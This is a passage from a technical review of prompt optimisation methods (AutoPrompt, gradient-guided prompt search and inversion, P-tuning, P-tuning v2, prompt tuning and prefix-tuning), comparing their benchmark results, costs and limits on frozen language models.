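An earlier method had already improved on LAMA's handwritten templates without using gradients. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact. They took the words between the two as a template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". They used a grammatical parser for sentences where the useful words come first, extracting "capital of x is y" from "The capital of France is Paris". They also paraphrased both the mined and the handwritten prompts by translating them into German and back. For each relation, they kept the prompt that helped the model get the most training facts right.

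Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect whether a model answers correctly. BERT's top prediction for "DirectX is developed by ____" was Intel, but for the mined prompt "____ released the DirectX" it was Microsoft, the right answer.

| Prompts for BERT-base | Precision at 1 on LAMA |
|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 |
| Best of the handwritten prompt and its paraphrases, for each relation | 34.1 |
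| Many prompts combined | 39.6 |
| AutoPrompt, 7 trigger tokens | 43.3 |

AutoPrompt did better with one prompt per relation than Jiang and colleagues did with many. Its search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in the test set. The gains were largest for relations that are hard to put into a short phrase. For the position an athlete plays, the handwritten prompt was "plays in ____ position", while AutoPrompt found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive ____", which is ungrammatical but contains mostly sporting terms. For place of birth, the plain prompt "was born in" worked about as well as any the search found.

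A prompt can also raise the score by steering the model towards common answers. Shin and colleagues tried to limit this by excluding trigger tokens that were proper nouns or answers in the training data. A prompt could still favour an answer without containing it, and Jiang and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0, so it is open to dispute how much of a LAMA score reflects knowledge.

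A further experiment tested how far BERT's answers came from the text it was given and how far from facts memorised in training. In *relation extraction*, the model gets a sentence that states a fact and has to extract the answer from it. With AutoPrompt, BERT got 90.7% right, compared with 58.0% for a purpose-built system from 2017. Shin and colleagues then put false answers into the sentences, for example by changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and ran the prompt search again on the altered data. BERT's score fell to 56.4%, while the older system's stayed about the same. Much of BERT's lead had come from memorised facts. This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants a model to extract facts from documents, since the documents may well contradict what the model learned in training.

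### Limits of the method

Shin and colleagues report that AutoPrompt did little better than chance in preliminary tests on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and RTE, an inference task. Handwritten prompts did no better, so the problem may be with prompting these models rather than with AutoPrompt's search.

If one label is much more common than the others, the search often finds a prompt that just makes the model predict that label more. On the original inference data, where 56.7% of the pairs are neutral, AutoPrompt reached only 65.0% accuracy with RoBERTa. Balancing the training data helps. The search is also brittle because it greedily chooses one swap at a time. Unlike writing a prompt by hand, the method requires labelled examples.

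The search also took a lot of computation. The SST-2 experiments ran for two days on eight graphics processors and covered two values of $k$, three sizes of label set and four prompt lengths. If they included every combination, each search took about 16 hours on one processor, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

AutoPrompt's prompts are also hard to read, but they are more than loose collections of relevant words. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports that they always lose a lot of accuracy when their tokens are shuffled. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) reports that deleting a single token hurts performance much more on some datasets than on others.

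Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked more closely at what each token does in 208 unreadable ten-token prompts, each of which made the autoregressive model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They found the prompts with a variant of GCG, a close relative of AutoPrompt that other researchers built to attack models. The variant collects the 256 highest-scoring tokens for each position in the prompt, tests 256 of the possible swaps at random, and keeps the best one.

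The search has to fill a fixed number of places, and about a fifth of the tokens it chose could be deleted without changing the output. The last token mattered most, and often led naturally into the continuation. The others were either fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, or keywords, which could be replaced only by a few tokens of similar meaning, such as "Tehran" by "Iran". The importance of the last token probably doesn't carry over to BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a blank.

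Rakotonirina and colleagues also call the original goal of replacing handwritten prompts "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond much better to plain instructions. The 19-point gain on BERT therefore doesn't reliably indicate what a developer would gain today.

### Later gradient-guided search

Gradient-guided search has improved a great deal since 2020. The clearest evidence comes from *prompt inversion*, the task of finding an input that makes a model produce a given output. This task is a good test of a search method because success is easy to check.

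In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a model's exact input from its scores for the next token. Their algorithm, SODA, represents each position in the prompt as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, rather than swapping one token for another. The model receives the matching weighted average of the embeddings. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture weights, and the search regularly checks whether taking the highest-weighted token at each position gives the right output. The search changes only the input, but the model has to accept vectors that match no token.

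On a model with 33 million weights, SODA recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens. GCG recovered 11.8% with a similar limit on computing time, and the best earlier method recovered 19.7%. Plain gradient descent on the embeddings reached 24.6%. Most of SODA's advantage came from changes to the optimiser, such as shrinking the weights at every step and regularly clearing the optimiser's running averages, rather than from blending tokens alone.

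Input length still severely limits SODA. It recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs but only 13.6% of ten-token ones. On the largest model tested, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and no inputs of nine or ten tokens. Ordinary English was easier to recover than random tokens. When SODA had only the output text and not the scores, its success rate on the small model dropped to 3.6%.

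A developer needs only a prompt that works, which is easier to find than one exact input. In *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, Denamganaï and Subr (2026) looked for any prompt that makes a model write a chosen 20-token text. They also used blended tokens, but added random noise to imitate choosing a single token and let the search adjust how sharp that choice should be at each position. With 80-token prompts and 2,048 steps, the outputs matched the targets almost perfectly on models of 135 million and 3 billion weights, even for targets the model was unlikely to write unprompted. Ten-token prompts did worse. The test used only 25 targets per model.

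A prompt for a task has to work on examples that the search never saw, and the evidence for this is more limited. Denamganaï and Subr report relative gains of 9% to 35% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but describe these experiments as preliminary. *GREATER* (2025) reports better results on GSM8K and two other collections of reasoning tasks than earlier prompt optimisers, including those that rely on feedback from a much stronger model. *GREATERPROMPT* (2025) explains that the method lets the model write out its reasoning before answering and computes the gradient of the loss through those steps. A short answer alone would give little information about which words in the prompt had helped.

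Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, give a fuller picture, with results for 24 separate tasks. Their method keeps AutoPrompt's gradient scores but replaces its greedy choice with a partly random one. It draws a replacement token at random, favouring those with good scores, and sometimes accepts a change that makes the prompt worse. Several searches run side by side, some much more willing to accept bad changes than others, and they trade prompts so that a search stuck in a dead end can escape. The quantity to minimise also includes a penalty for unlikely text:

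$$U(\rho) = -\log P(\rho) - \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid \rho, x_i)$$

Here $\rho$ is the prompt, $P(\rho)$ is the probability the language model assigns to it as ordinary text, and the $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the example inputs and their correct answers.

The search started from prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had written for itself with APE, a method in which a language model proposes instructions and keeps those that work best. It raised average accuracy from 60.04% to 63.23% and took about ten times as long as APE. Thirteen tasks improved, nine got worse and two stayed the same. Accuracy on one task, giving the second letter of a word, rose from 10% to 63% because the original prompt had mistakenly asked for the second-to-last letter. Without that task, the average gain would have been about one percentage point.

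The penalty made the prompts more readable, but not always more accurate descriptions of the task. When the task was to name the larger of two animals, the improved prompt included the instruction to "take two numbers and find the one that is more significant". Accuracy still rose from 51% to 66%.

The losses came from overfitting. On a task of picking out the members of a category, the search more than halved $U$, but accuracy on new examples fell from 81% to 49%. Each search used only six examples, and most of the prompts were 20 tokens long. Yu and colleagues proved that a text prompt reliably carries over to new examples only if the number of training examples is at least roughly proportional to the prompt's length. By that standard, six examples were too few, but AutoPrompt had plenty, with hundreds of facts for five or seven trigger tokens.

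## How P-tuning trains prompt vectors through a small encoder

Unlike AutoPrompt, P-tuning keeps the trained vectors. Xiao Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced it in March 2021, after noticing that trivial details of a text prompt could greatly change a model's score.

One example comes from the LAMA relation that links a place to its country. With the prompt "[X] is located in which country? ____", BERT-base got 31.4% of the facts right. Adding the word "In" before the blank raised this to 51.1%. Accuracy varied similarly on RTE, the inference task on which AutoPrompt had done little better than chance. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, was trained on 32 examples with each of four sensible wordings, and its accuracy ranged from 51% to 70%. Swapping the two sentences in "Does [one] agree with [the other]?" changed it by six points. The ranking had no obvious connection with the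 prompts' grammar or meaning, so a developer could not have picked the best one by reading them.

### The template and the encoder

A P-tuning template fixes where the trained vectors go, and they can go anywhere in the input. For a LAMA relation such as place of birth, the template for BERT has three groups of three:

$$[h_1, h_2, h_3,\; e(\text{Dante}),\; h_4, h_5, h_6,\; e(\text{blank}),\; h_7, h_8, h_9]$$

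Here $e(\cdot)$ is an ordinary embedding, and the nine vectors $h_i$ are the soft prompt, which is the same for every person in the dataset. The version for GPT models leaves out the last group of these vectors so that the blank comes at the end.

Instead of training the $h_i$ directly, P-tuning produces them with a *prompt encoder*, a small network that trains along with the prompt. Each position has a trainable starting vector $v_i$. A bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, reads the starting vectors from left to right and from right to left. A two-layer network (MLP) then turns the two results at each position into a prompt vector:

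$$h_i = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\big[\overrightarrow{\mathrm{LSTM}}(v_1, \dots, v_i)\,;\; \overleftarrow{\mathrm{LSTM}}(v_m, \dots, v_i)\big]\big)$$

The encoder can stay on the developer's machine. When the host returns the gradient $g_i$ for each prompt vector, the developer's machine continues the chain rule from there into the encoder:

$$\nabla_\phi L = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} g_i$$

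The symbol $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights and the starting vectors. The host doesn't need to know about the encoder, and the traffic is the same as for a soft prompt of the same length trained without an encoder. After training, the developer runs the encoder one last time, saves the $h_i$ and discards the encoder.

The encoder can be much larger than the prompt it produces. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods that train few weights, used an LSTM encoder with a hidden size of 768 to make 100 prompt vectors for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. If the LSTM is bidirectional, as in the original design, it has at least 30 million weights, over 70 times as many numbers as the prompt. The weights and Adam's running averages together need about 360 MB of memory, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

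"GPT Understands, Too", the paper that introduced P-tuning, gives two reasons for using an encoder. The first is the risk of a poor local minimum, a point where no small step lowers the loss although much better prompts exist elsewhere. Pretraining leaves the embeddings of real words scattered far apart, and gradient descent tends to stay close to where it starts, so training from a random starting point may never reach a good prompt. The second is the belief that prompt vectors should depend on each other, as the words of a natural prompt do. The LSTM links the vectors by computing each one from all the starting vectors, whereas vectors trained separately have no built-in link.

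Training the vectors directly could produce any vectors that the encoder can, so neither reason implies that the encoder makes better prompts possible. The encoder can only change which prompt the training finds, and experiments are needed to show whether that helps.

A P-tuning prompt can also contain a few real words or punctuation marks, called *anchor tokens*, whose embeddings stay fixed. For RTE, the template consists of the first sentence, some trained vectors, the second sentence, a question mark, more trained vectors and the blank. The question mark presents the second sentence as something to be checked, and it made a considerable difference to the results. A developer still has to choose the anchor tokens by hand, but this involves much less wording than writing a full prompt.

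### Facts from frozen models

The LAMA experiments matter most for input-gradient access because the model stayed frozen. BERT-base scored 52.3 with nine P-tuning prompt vectors, which contain only 6,912 numbers in total, and 51.6 when the researchers fine-tuned all of its 110 million weights.

These scores come from a subset of LAMA whose answers appear in the vocabularies of both BERT and GPT-2. On the full set, P-tuning scored 48.3, five points higher than AutoPrompt.

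The largest gain was for MegatronLM, an autoregressive model with 11 billion weights that was too big for the researchers to fine-tune effectively. It scored 23.1 with handwritten prompts and 64.2 with P-tuning. The handwritten score is suspiciously low for a model of that size, since BERT-base, with a hundredth of the weights, scored 31.1 with handwritten prompts on the full set. MegatronLM probably had many of the answers stored in its weights but continued the sentences in some other way. A year or "a small house" can follow "Dante was born in" as easily as a city can. BERT's output is more constrained because it fills a single blank.

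As with AutoPrompt, some of the gain may come from steering the model towards common answers, which is hard to check because the nine prompt vectors are unreadable. The increase from 23.1 to 64.2 therefore shows how much tuning a prompt can improve a large frozen model's answers, but not how many of the facts the model already knew.

### SuperGLUE with trained weights

On SuperGLUE, the researchers trained the model's weights together with the prompt, which a developer can't do with input gradients alone. The table shows average scores on seven of the eight tasks after training on the full training sets.

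| Model | Fine-tuning without a prompt | Fine-tuning with a handwritten prompt | P-tuning with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.2 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT2-base | 63.0 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| BERT-large | 72.5 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT2-medium | 63.1 | 74.9 | 75.6 |

The P-tuning paper used its GPT-2 results to argue against the view, held by most researchers in 2021, that BERT-style models were better at understanding language than GPT-style models of similar size. The results in the table support that argument, but P-tuning's trained vectors contributed little to them. GPT2-base scored 7.4 points higher with P-tuning than with plain fine-tuning, and a handwritten prompt accounts for 7.2 of those points. Across the four models, replacing the handwritten prompt with trained vectors added between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

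P-tuning seemed to help much more when training data was scarce. With 32 training examples, ALBERT scored 76.5% on RTE using P-tuning, against an average of 62.1% using PET, which fine-tunes a model on handwritten prompts. ALBERT with P-tuning also beat GPT-3, a far larger model not trained on the tasks, on six of the seven.

For these results, the researchers used a development set of another 32 examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The version of ALBERT that scored 76.5% on the full RTE test had got only 18 of those 32 right, barely better than chance. A set that small can't reliably separate a good run from a bad one.

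Later the same year, a team that included several of P-tuning's inventors repeated the comparison in *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). They randomly split the labelled examples into training and development sets several times and chose the settings that did best on average. P-tuning had previously led PET by 14 points on RTE, but its score fell from 76.5% to 63.3%, while PET scored 72.8%. P-tuning did much better than PET on CB, another inference task, and still had a slightly higher overall average, 71.8 to 70.7. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the averages were 79.5 and 79.0. The team concluded that earlier papers had generally misjudged both the scores of such methods and the gaps between them.

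The 2023 revision of the P-tuning paper makes a more modest case. Its abstract no longer compares GPT with BERT. It presents P-tuning as a way to stabilize prompting by adding trained vectors to an ordinary text prompt, which narrows the performance gap between good and bad wordings. Real words, which were optional in the 2021 version as anchor tokens, are now part of the basic method. The abstract still reports sizeable gains on LAMA and SuperGLUE and describes P-tuning as generally effective for both frozen and trained models. The claim about frozen models matters most to a developer without access to the weights, but it is too broad for small models.

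### Trained vectors at every layer: P-tuning v2

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *P-Tuning*, tested prompts on frozen models across a wider range of tasks. BERT-large's scores on RTE show how much the earlier SuperGLUE results had relied on training the model's weights. It had scored 75.5% when the weights were trained along with the prompt, but scored 53.5%, close to guessing, when the weights were frozen and trained vectors were added only at the input.

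Their remedy, P-tuning v2, puts a separate set of trained prompt vectors at every layer of the network, where the model's own vectors for the text can draw on them. The paper credits earlier work for this idea, including *prefix-tuning*, which Li and Liang built for text generation. The extra vectors raise the number of trained values to between 0.1% and 3% of the model's size. Vectors in the later layers also affect the prediction more directly than vectors at the input, whose effect must pass through the whole network.

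P-tuning v2 also replaces the label words with a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's output vector, as in ordinary fine-tuning. This made little difference to accuracy on SST-2 (96.3%, against 95.8% with label words), but it lets the method handle tasks that need a label for every word in a text.

The table compares the three approaches. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages. CoNLL03 tests whether a model can mark the names of people, places and organisations, and SQuAD 1.1 tests whether it can find the words in a passage that answer a question. BoolQ scores are accuracies. The others are F1 scores, which combine the share of the right words that a model finds with the share of its choices that are right.

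| Model and task | Fine-tuning | Vectors at the input only | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (335 million), BoolQ | 77.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 |
| RoBERTa-large (355 million), BoolQ | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 |
| GLM (2 billion), BoolQ | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 |
| GLM (10 billion), BoolQ | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, CoNLL03 | 92.6 | 86.1 | 92.8 |
| BERT-large, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.1 | 8.5 | 86.0 |
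| RoBERTa-large, SQuAD 1.1 | 94.6 | 12.0 | 94.4 |

Liu and colleagues say that P-tuning v2 matches fine-tuning across model sizes and tasks. It nearly does with RoBERTa, but with BERT-large it stayed five points behind on SQuAD 1.1 and eight behind on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. Using prompt vectors only at the input did much worse on small models, and failed almost completely on SQuAD 1.1. At 10 billion weights, this method caught up with fine-tuning on BoolQ but was still about three points behind on RTE and almost seven behind on ReCoRD, a reading task.

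Prompts were also least useful in the layers nearest the input. When the researchers added trained vectors to only some of BERT-large's 24 layers, using later layers always worked better than using the same number of early ones. On RTE, using the last eight layers worked almost as well as using all 24.

To support P-tuning v2, a host would have to accept vectors at every layer and return a gradient for each, so for BERT-large the traffic would be at least 24 times that of an input prompt of the same length. The host would also have to return the model's output vectors or train the classifier itself. A developer limited to input gradients therefore has to use an input prompt, which is weaker, though the results on GLM suggest that the loss in performance is much smaller with a large model.

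### Later tests of the encoder

P-tuning v2 made the encoder optional. Liu and colleagues compared directly trained vectors with vectors from a two-layer encoder without an LSTM. The encoder helped on RTE and one named-entity recognition task, made no clear difference on BoolQ, and hurt on a semantic role labeling task, which involves identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. On three of the four tasks, prompts with an encoder reached their best score at a shorter length than prompts without one.

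In *Residual Prompt Tuning*, Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested encoders on prompts at the input of frozen models, the relevant case for input-gradient access. The table shows average SuperGLUE scores with ten prompt vectors.

| Frozen model | LSTM encoder | Two-layer encoder | No encoder | Residual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (770 million) | 43.2 | 61.2 | 68.7 | 71.4 |
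| T5-Base (220 million) | 30.7 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| BERT-base (110 million) | 57.9 | 58.0 | 57.7 | 61.2 |

On both T5 models, the LSTM did far worse than no encoder at all. With 100 vectors, the gap on T5-Large shrank but was still 14 points. Some of the LSTM's scores are too low to come from wrong choices alone. T5-Large scored 0 on COPA, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50. T5 has to generate its answer as text, so its output was presumably not a valid answer. BERT used a classifier that can only pick one of the labels, which may be why the LSTM did no harm there. Different training settings might have made the LSTM work on T5, but a method that fails this badly without careful settings is a poor choice when each training step costs money.

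The residual encoder in the last column adds each starting vector back to the network's output:

$$h_i = v_i + \mathrm{MLP}(v_i)$$

Training can then change the prompt directly through $v_i$, while the network adds a correction. This version had the best average on all three models and learned faster than the others. It processes each vector separately, so the vectors are linked only by shared network weights. Its success suggests that an encoder can make training easier, but does not support the idea that prompt vectors need to be computed from one another.

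An encoder may also help a prompt carry over to unfamiliar inputs. In *Cross-Prompt Encoder for Low-Performing Languages*, Mikaberidze, Saghinadze and colleagues (2025) trained 20-vector prompts for XLM-R, a frozen multilingual model, to sort texts by topic. They used labelled examples in seven major languages and tested the prompts on nearly 200 others. In the languages XLM-R handles worst, the encoder raised accuracy from 36.0% to 39.1%. In languages XLM-R had seen in pretraining, it lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.5%. A prompt that combined encoder vectors with directly trained ones reached 86.6% in those languages and 37.3% in the ones XLM-R handles worst. These differences are small, though each figure is an average over ten runs.

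The clearest theoretical argument for an encoder applies to prefix-tuning rather than P-tuning. In a transformer, each position has a *key*, which determines how much other positions attend to it, and a *value*, the information it passes on. Prefix-tuning trains separate keys and values at every layer, and an encoder ties them together by producing both from one starting vector. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified model of attention and showed that this tie lets training find good parameters from fewer examples. A prompt at the input already has the tie, because the network computes its key and value from the same vector, so the argument gives no reason to add an encoder there.

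Belanec and colleagues still include P-tuning with an LSTM among their standard methods, but say that in practice most people use LoRA and its relatives. Two papers from 2026, *How You Begin is How You Reason* and *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning*, train soft prompts without an encoder. Both copy the embeddings of a written text into the prompt and then train those vectors directly. Starting from real words addresses the concern about random starting points more simply than an encoder does, and it needs no extra network on the developer's machine.

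## How prompt tuning trains prompt vectors directly

Prompt tuning, the simplest of the three methods, came out in April 2021, a month after P-tuning. Lester and colleagues at Google put a block of vectors in front of the input text and trained only those vectors, keeping the model's weights fixed. They used no prompt encoder or anchor tokens. On a large enough model, this worked as well as full fine-tuning.

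### The formula and the settings

T5, the model they used, has an encoder that reads the whole input, with every position able to attend to every other, and a decoder that then writes the answer from left to right. T5 writes even a label as text, such as "True" or "False".

The encoder receives the prompt vectors $P_e$ stacked on the embedded text $X_e$. Training looks for the prompt that makes the right answers $Y$ most probable, while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed:

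$$\max_{P_e} \sum_{(X,Y)} \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(Y \mid [P_e; X_e])$$

The only gradient prompt tuning needs is the input gradient at the prompt's positions, which the host in the Stanford proposal would return.

Lester and colleagues compared three ways to initialize the prompt. The first fills it with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The second copies the embeddings of tokens drawn from the 5,000 most common in T5's vocabulary. The third copies the embeddings of the task's possible answers, averaging them where an answer has several tokens, and fills any remaining places with common tokens. Since the model has to produce those answers, including them in the prompt should steer it towards valid ones.

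The standard setup used 100 vectors, initialized from the class labels and trained for 30,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was 0.3, compared with 0.001 for full fine-tuning. Lester and Constant (2022) stress in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* that this unusually high rate was important for good results. The team ran 40 trials to find settings for prompt tuning. A developer who pays a host for every step would want to avoid that expense.

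### Retraining T5 to continue ordinary text

T5's original training made it a poor fit for prompt tuning at first. Google had trained it on sentences in which special markers replaced some of the text, and T5 had to output each missing piece after its marker. Its training inputs therefore always contained markers, and the outputs it learned to produce always began with one. Full fine-tuning easily overrides this pattern, but Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt could not, because the decoder's weights stay fixed.

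They therefore trained all of T5's weights on the ordinary task of continuing a text for up to 100,000 more steps, a tenth as many as in the original training. Each model needs this extra training only once and can then be used for any number of tasks.

Without the extra training, results were erratic across model sizes. The smallest T5 beat the three mid-sized ones, which on many tasks never learned to write a valid label and scored zero. Usually they copied part of the input or wrote nothing. Repeated runs gave almost the same scores, so chance does not explain the failures. Adding a marker to the start of each correct answer, to make the task more like T5's original training, hardly helped. Only T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, did well without the extra training.

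A developer without the weights could not have fixed this problem, so prompt tuning through a host depends on how the host trained the model. GPT-style models shouldn't have this problem, because they learn to continue ordinary text from the start.

### Scores by model size

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on SuperGLUE with five sizes of T5, from 77 million to 11 billion weights. On small models, it scored well below full fine-tuning. The gap shrank as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights prompt tuning matched the stronger of two fine-tuned baselines, a T5 trained on all eight tasks together.

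Prompt tuning also did far better than written prompts. T5-Large (783 million weights) with a trained prompt beat GPT-3 (175 billion weights) with a handwritten one. But the T5 prompts were trained on the full training sets, while GPT-3 was given only a few worked examples.

Five prompts trained for each SuperGLUE task with T5-XXL averaged 90.5 on the development sets. A majority vote among the five scored 91.3, slightly more than the 91.0 from picking the best single prompt for each task. Voting requires processing every question five times, but one copy of the model can do this in a single batch. Five fine-tuned versions of T5-XXL would need five copies of its weights.

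These scores are probably a little too high, because the team used the development sets both to choose which version of each prompt to keep and to report the final score. Two of the sets are also very small. CB, for example, has 56 examples, so each answer is worth almost two points.

The evidence that prompt tuning matches fine-tuning at 11 billion weights also comes from a single family of models. In the P-tuning v2 experiments on GLM, a model of similar size, input prompts matched fine-tuning on only some tasks.

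### Prompt length and starting vectors

Most of the models needed more than one prompt vector to do well. Going from 1 to 20 usually helped a lot, going beyond 20 helped only slightly, and going beyond 100 seemed to slightly hurt the larger models. The choice of starting vectors mattered a great deal on small models, where class labels worked best and random numbers did worse. On T5-XXL these differences disappeared, and a single vector was enough for strong results.

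Short prompts also trained much faster. On BoolQ, using 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips, T5-XXL took this long to come within 1% of its usual score:

| Prompt length | Average time |
|---|---|
| 1 vector | 21 minutes |
| 20 vectors | 53 minutes |
| 50 vectors | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 vectors | 3 hours 51 minutes |

A longer prompt slows each step, but by much less than a factor of eleven, so the long prompts must also have needed more steps. A short prompt is a good first choice for a developer tuning a very large model through a host.

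### Transfer to other kinds of text

A developer's training examples rarely look exactly like the texts that arrive later. To test the effect of this difference, Lester and colleagues trained T5-XXL on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, and then measured its F1 score on question sets from other sources.

| Test set | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
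| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Lester and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning copes better with unfamiliar text, because freezing the weights preserves the model's general knowledge of language and a small prompt has less room to overfit. The evidence is thin. The 12.5-point gain on TextbookQA is large, but prompt tuning did 0.1 points worse on average on the other five unfamiliar datasets. They point out that DROP, where prompt tuning did worse, comes from Wikipedia like the training data, but that doesn't explain why it also did worse on DuoRC.

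A second test used two tasks in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP uses questions from Quora, and MRPC uses sentences from news articles. Prompts trained on QQP scored 76.3% on MRPC, against 73.1% for full fine-tuning. When trained on MRPC and tested on QQP, the two methods were almost level, with 75.4% for prompts and 74.9% for full fine-tuning.

### Words nearest to the trained vectors

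Lester and colleagues tried to interpret the trained prompts by finding the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings were closest in direction to each prompt vector. The five nearest tokens usually had closely related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors were not related in this way, so training seems to produce vectors that resemble words.

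The task's labels often appeared among the nearest tokens. They turned up even in prompts that had started from random numbers or common words, which is evidence that storing the possible answers is useful. The evidence is weaker for prompts that had started from the labels, because some vectors may just not have moved far. Prompts for BoolQ had many neighbours like "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science.

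However, the nearest words did not form anything like an instruction when read in order. In long prompts, several vectors often had the same neighbours, which suggests that 100 vectors were more than the task needed.

### Prefix-tuning

Prefix-tuning, published three months earlier, inserts trained vectors at every layer, so the model doesn't have to compute the deeper ones from the input prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) tested the method on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights, by having it write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. Prefix-tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written answers, compared with 68.2 for full fine-tuning. Training ten vectors at the input only lowered the score to 62.2, and twenty vectors did no better. That version is nearly the same as prompt tuning, and its poor score on a small model fits what Lester and colleagues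 found with T5.

Prefix-tuning was harder to train. Li and Liang found it very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, so they used a large extra network to produce the prefix during training. Prompt tuning on T5 didn't need one. Their results do add support for the idea that frozen models perform well on unfamiliar material. On WebNLG, which asks for descriptions of facts from a database, prefix-tuning scored 45.6 on topics missing from the training data, while fine-tuning scored 27.7. With GPT-2 Large the gap was much smaller, 47.7 to 43.1.

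### Slow and unstable training

Later researchers often found soft prompts hard to train. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists unsolved problems with the method, including sensitivity to the learning rate and inconsistent results from different starting points.

The worst results come from Belanec and colleagues, who tested prompt tuning with 100 vectors on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. It averaged 50.0 across their tasks, compared with 80.1 for LoRA. On some tasks the F1 score was zero, mostly because the trained model gave the same label every time. They think tuning the settings for each dataset would probably have helped. Still, prompt tuning can evidently be unreliable even on a model with billions of weights.

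To find the cause of the instability, Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023) plotted in *PTP* how the loss changes when the input embeddings move slightly. They found many sharp peaks, where a tiny change makes the loss jump. They also trained RoBERTa-large five times on each of three SuperGLUE tasks, changing only the random seed. The variance of the scores was 8 to 12 times as high as with fine-tuning. These runs used P-tuning v2, which adds vectors at every layer, so the figures may not hold for prompts added only at the input.

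The proposed remedy is to train on slightly altered copies of the examples as well as the originals, which smooths out the peaks. This raised the average SuperGLUE score by about two points. One version adds random noise to the text's embeddings. Another uses the gradient to find the small change that increases the loss most, so a host would have to return gradients for the text of each example as well as for the prompt.

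The residual encoder of Razdaibiedina and colleagues sped up training, but an ordinary two-layer encoder learned more slowly than plain prompt tuning. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) instead adds to the loss a penalty that depends on the prompt's geometric structure. With this penalty, Gemma-2B needed 62 steps instead of 118 to get a chosen set of GSM8K problems completely right, and the larger Qwen1.5-14B needed 4 instead of 7. This task is much easier than learning a prompt that works on new problems, so these step counts are not comparable with the 30,000 steps in the T5 experiments.

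### What a soft prompt can make a frozen model do

Some limits on soft prompts come from the way attention works. At each position, a transformer takes a weighted average of the values at all positions, with weights that add up to 1. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ of the text, and $t_i$ the resulting average. Now add one prompt vector with value $v$, and suppose that position $i$ gives it a weight of $\alpha_i$. The softmax that produces the weights gains one extra term in its denominator, and nothing else changes. Every part of the text therefore loses attention in the same proportion:

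$$a'_{ij} = (1 - \alpha_i)\, a_{ij} \qquad\qquad t'_i = \alpha_i v + (1 - \alpha_i)\, t_i$$

If the word "it" gave twice as much attention to "dog" as to "ball" before the prompt was added, it still does afterward. The prompt can only mix in $v$, which is the same for every text, whereas fine-tuning can change the $a_{ij}$.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived this result in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and tested its practical effect on small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning the model to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a prefix for the same task gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

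Prefixes did much better when the model already had the necessary skills. Another model was trained on a random mix of four tasks (sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one and adding two), with nothing in the input to show which one was wanted. It picked the right task about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix raised accuracy on any chosen task to at least 90%. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a prefix reached 93% on a new combination, sorting upwards and then adding one. It reached 1% on counting how often each digit appears, which requires a different skill.

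Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out and combine skills learned in pretraining but can't teach entirely new ones. This may partly explain why prompt tuning works better on larger models, which have more skills to bring out.

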